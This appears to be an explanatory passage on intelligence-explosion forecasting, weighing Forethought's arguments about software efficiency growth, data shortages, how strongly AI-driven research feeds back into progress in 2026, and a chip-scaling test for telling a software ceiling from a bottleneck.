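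In Davidson and Houlden's median explosion, software efficiency initially doubles every 11 days. If it improved only when a new model arrived every three months, each model would need software about 300 times as efficient as the last to keep up that pace. But companies can also improve a model between major training runs, and more efficient software can make training faster. Forethought expects that a very fast explosion would probably require companies to use less computation for training. A minimum generation time would therefore make the fastest forecasts less likely, but it wouldn't prevent software from eventually reaching a ceiling. At one doubling a month, software efficiency would grow by 10 OOMs in less than three years.

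### Shortages of data

AI companies have trained models on rapidly growing amounts of data. That growth can't continue at the same rate if the computation for training stays fixed. Forethought argues that an intelligence explosion wouldn't need data to keep growing that fast, because software progress includes learning the same skills from less data, and researchers can use the same data in many experiments.

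Improving data quality is harder. Companies now pay experts to demonstrate difficult tasks and build training exercises from software that people have written. Once AI surpasses the experts, it has to create better examples itself. It could do so by thinking longer about each problem, or by setting itself tasks whose solutions are easier to check than to find.

Progress could also slow if an AI that matches human researchers on familiar methods falls behind them on its own inventions. Current models learn about the Transformer from millions of explanations, discussions and programs, not just the paper that introduced it. An AI that invents a replacement will have nothing comparable to learn from, which will matter more if it still needs far more examples than a person does. It could write new training material, but this would take time and computation.

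Forethought concludes that data shortages would slow every step without ending the acceleration. Suppose AI would otherwise take 4 months to go from human-level to somewhat superhuman and 1 month to go from there to superintelligence. If both steps take 50% longer, they last 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second still takes a quarter as long as the first. Forethought would be surprised if the shortages more than doubled the length of an intelligence explosion.

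The conclusion depends on the shortage being about equally severe at every step. If the first step took 50% longer but the second took six times as long, both would last 6 months and progress would not accelerate. This could happen if an AI's work became harder to check as the AI moved further beyond human ability. Forethought gives a reason to expect a single slowdown, since people can't provide superhuman examples for either step, but it has no measurements from AI beyond human ability. A reader of the article also suspected that acceleration might be difficult before AI learns as efficiently as people do, because a researcher has to develop good judgement about new methods from only a few examples.

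Creating data also uses the same chips as experiments and training, so even if AI can always produce the data it needs, a shortage of data could become a shortage of computation. A lack of data could matter more before the explosion, because there are far fewer records of good research judgement than of good code. Forethought considers it plausible that this scarcity will delay the automation of AI research.

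### How strong the loop is in 2026

AI already does part of the work of improving AI, but there is no accepted measure of how strongly this feeds back into progress. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the nine economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) say that people have used "recursive self-improvement" to mean very different things, which has caused much confusion. They leave open whether AI capabilities, which have grown rapidly for five years, will start to grow faster. According to Tadepalli, the economists' paper also separates capability from efficiency, but it focuses on measuring how progress responds overall to its inputs rather than deriving that response from individual research tasks.

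Companies' own statistics mostly measure how much work AI does. Anthropic divided its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by the staff time spent on each and rated how far AI had automated them. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that its AI, Claude, "leads" 26% of this work, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervise the work.

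Such a rapid rise is consistent with Tadepalli's high estimate of capability returns, but it doesn't show that research is accelerating by the same amount. If AI could do 26% of the tasks without help and people still had to do the rest, research could become at most 2.2 times as productive under his baseline elasticity. Forethought guesses that at a later stage, when a company's AIs alone could make as much progress as its human researchers alone, software would improve about three times as fast as without AI, and overall AI progress would be about twice as fast.

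### Telling a ceiling from a bottleneck

If progress stalls on a fixed stock of chips, software may be near its ceiling, or chips or another input may be scarce. Researchers can tell which by supplying more of the inputs that may be scarce. More chips or better data should restore progress if a shortage of them caused the stall, but neither can improve software that is already at its ceiling.

Suppose a company buys ten times as many chips after its software has almost stopped improving. Its AI will probably become more capable whether or not its software has reached its ceiling, because effective compute rises with the number of chips. To check software efficiency separately, the company could use the new chips for research and then run the resulting software on the original number of chips. If the new software outperforms the old software there, the old software wasn't at its ceiling. Testing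 only on the larger cluster could be misleading, since some algorithms the company already had may work better at that scale.

| Cause of the slowdown | Effect of ten times the chips on software progress | Effect of plentiful new data |
|---|---|---|
| Too few experiments | Progress recovers | Little |
| Low returns to research | Progress speeds up, then slows again | Little |
| Minimum generation time | Little, unless more chips shorten each round | Little |
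| Too little useful data | Some recovery, if AI can generate the data | Progress recovers |
| Ceiling on software | None | None |

A minimum generation time also looks different from a ceiling before any test, because it holds the growth rate steady instead of pushing it towards zero. Training data can be harder to classify. Ord lists it as a ceiling, but under this test, a limit that disappears when a company collects more data is a bottleneck.

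A successful test can rule out a ceiling, but software may still have room to improve after a failed one. Researchers may lack an important idea, or may need more than ten times the chips to find it. The evidence that Vintsyuk's method for comparing strings was near its limit came from a mathematical argument, not from faster computers, and no comparable argument exists for software that does AI research.
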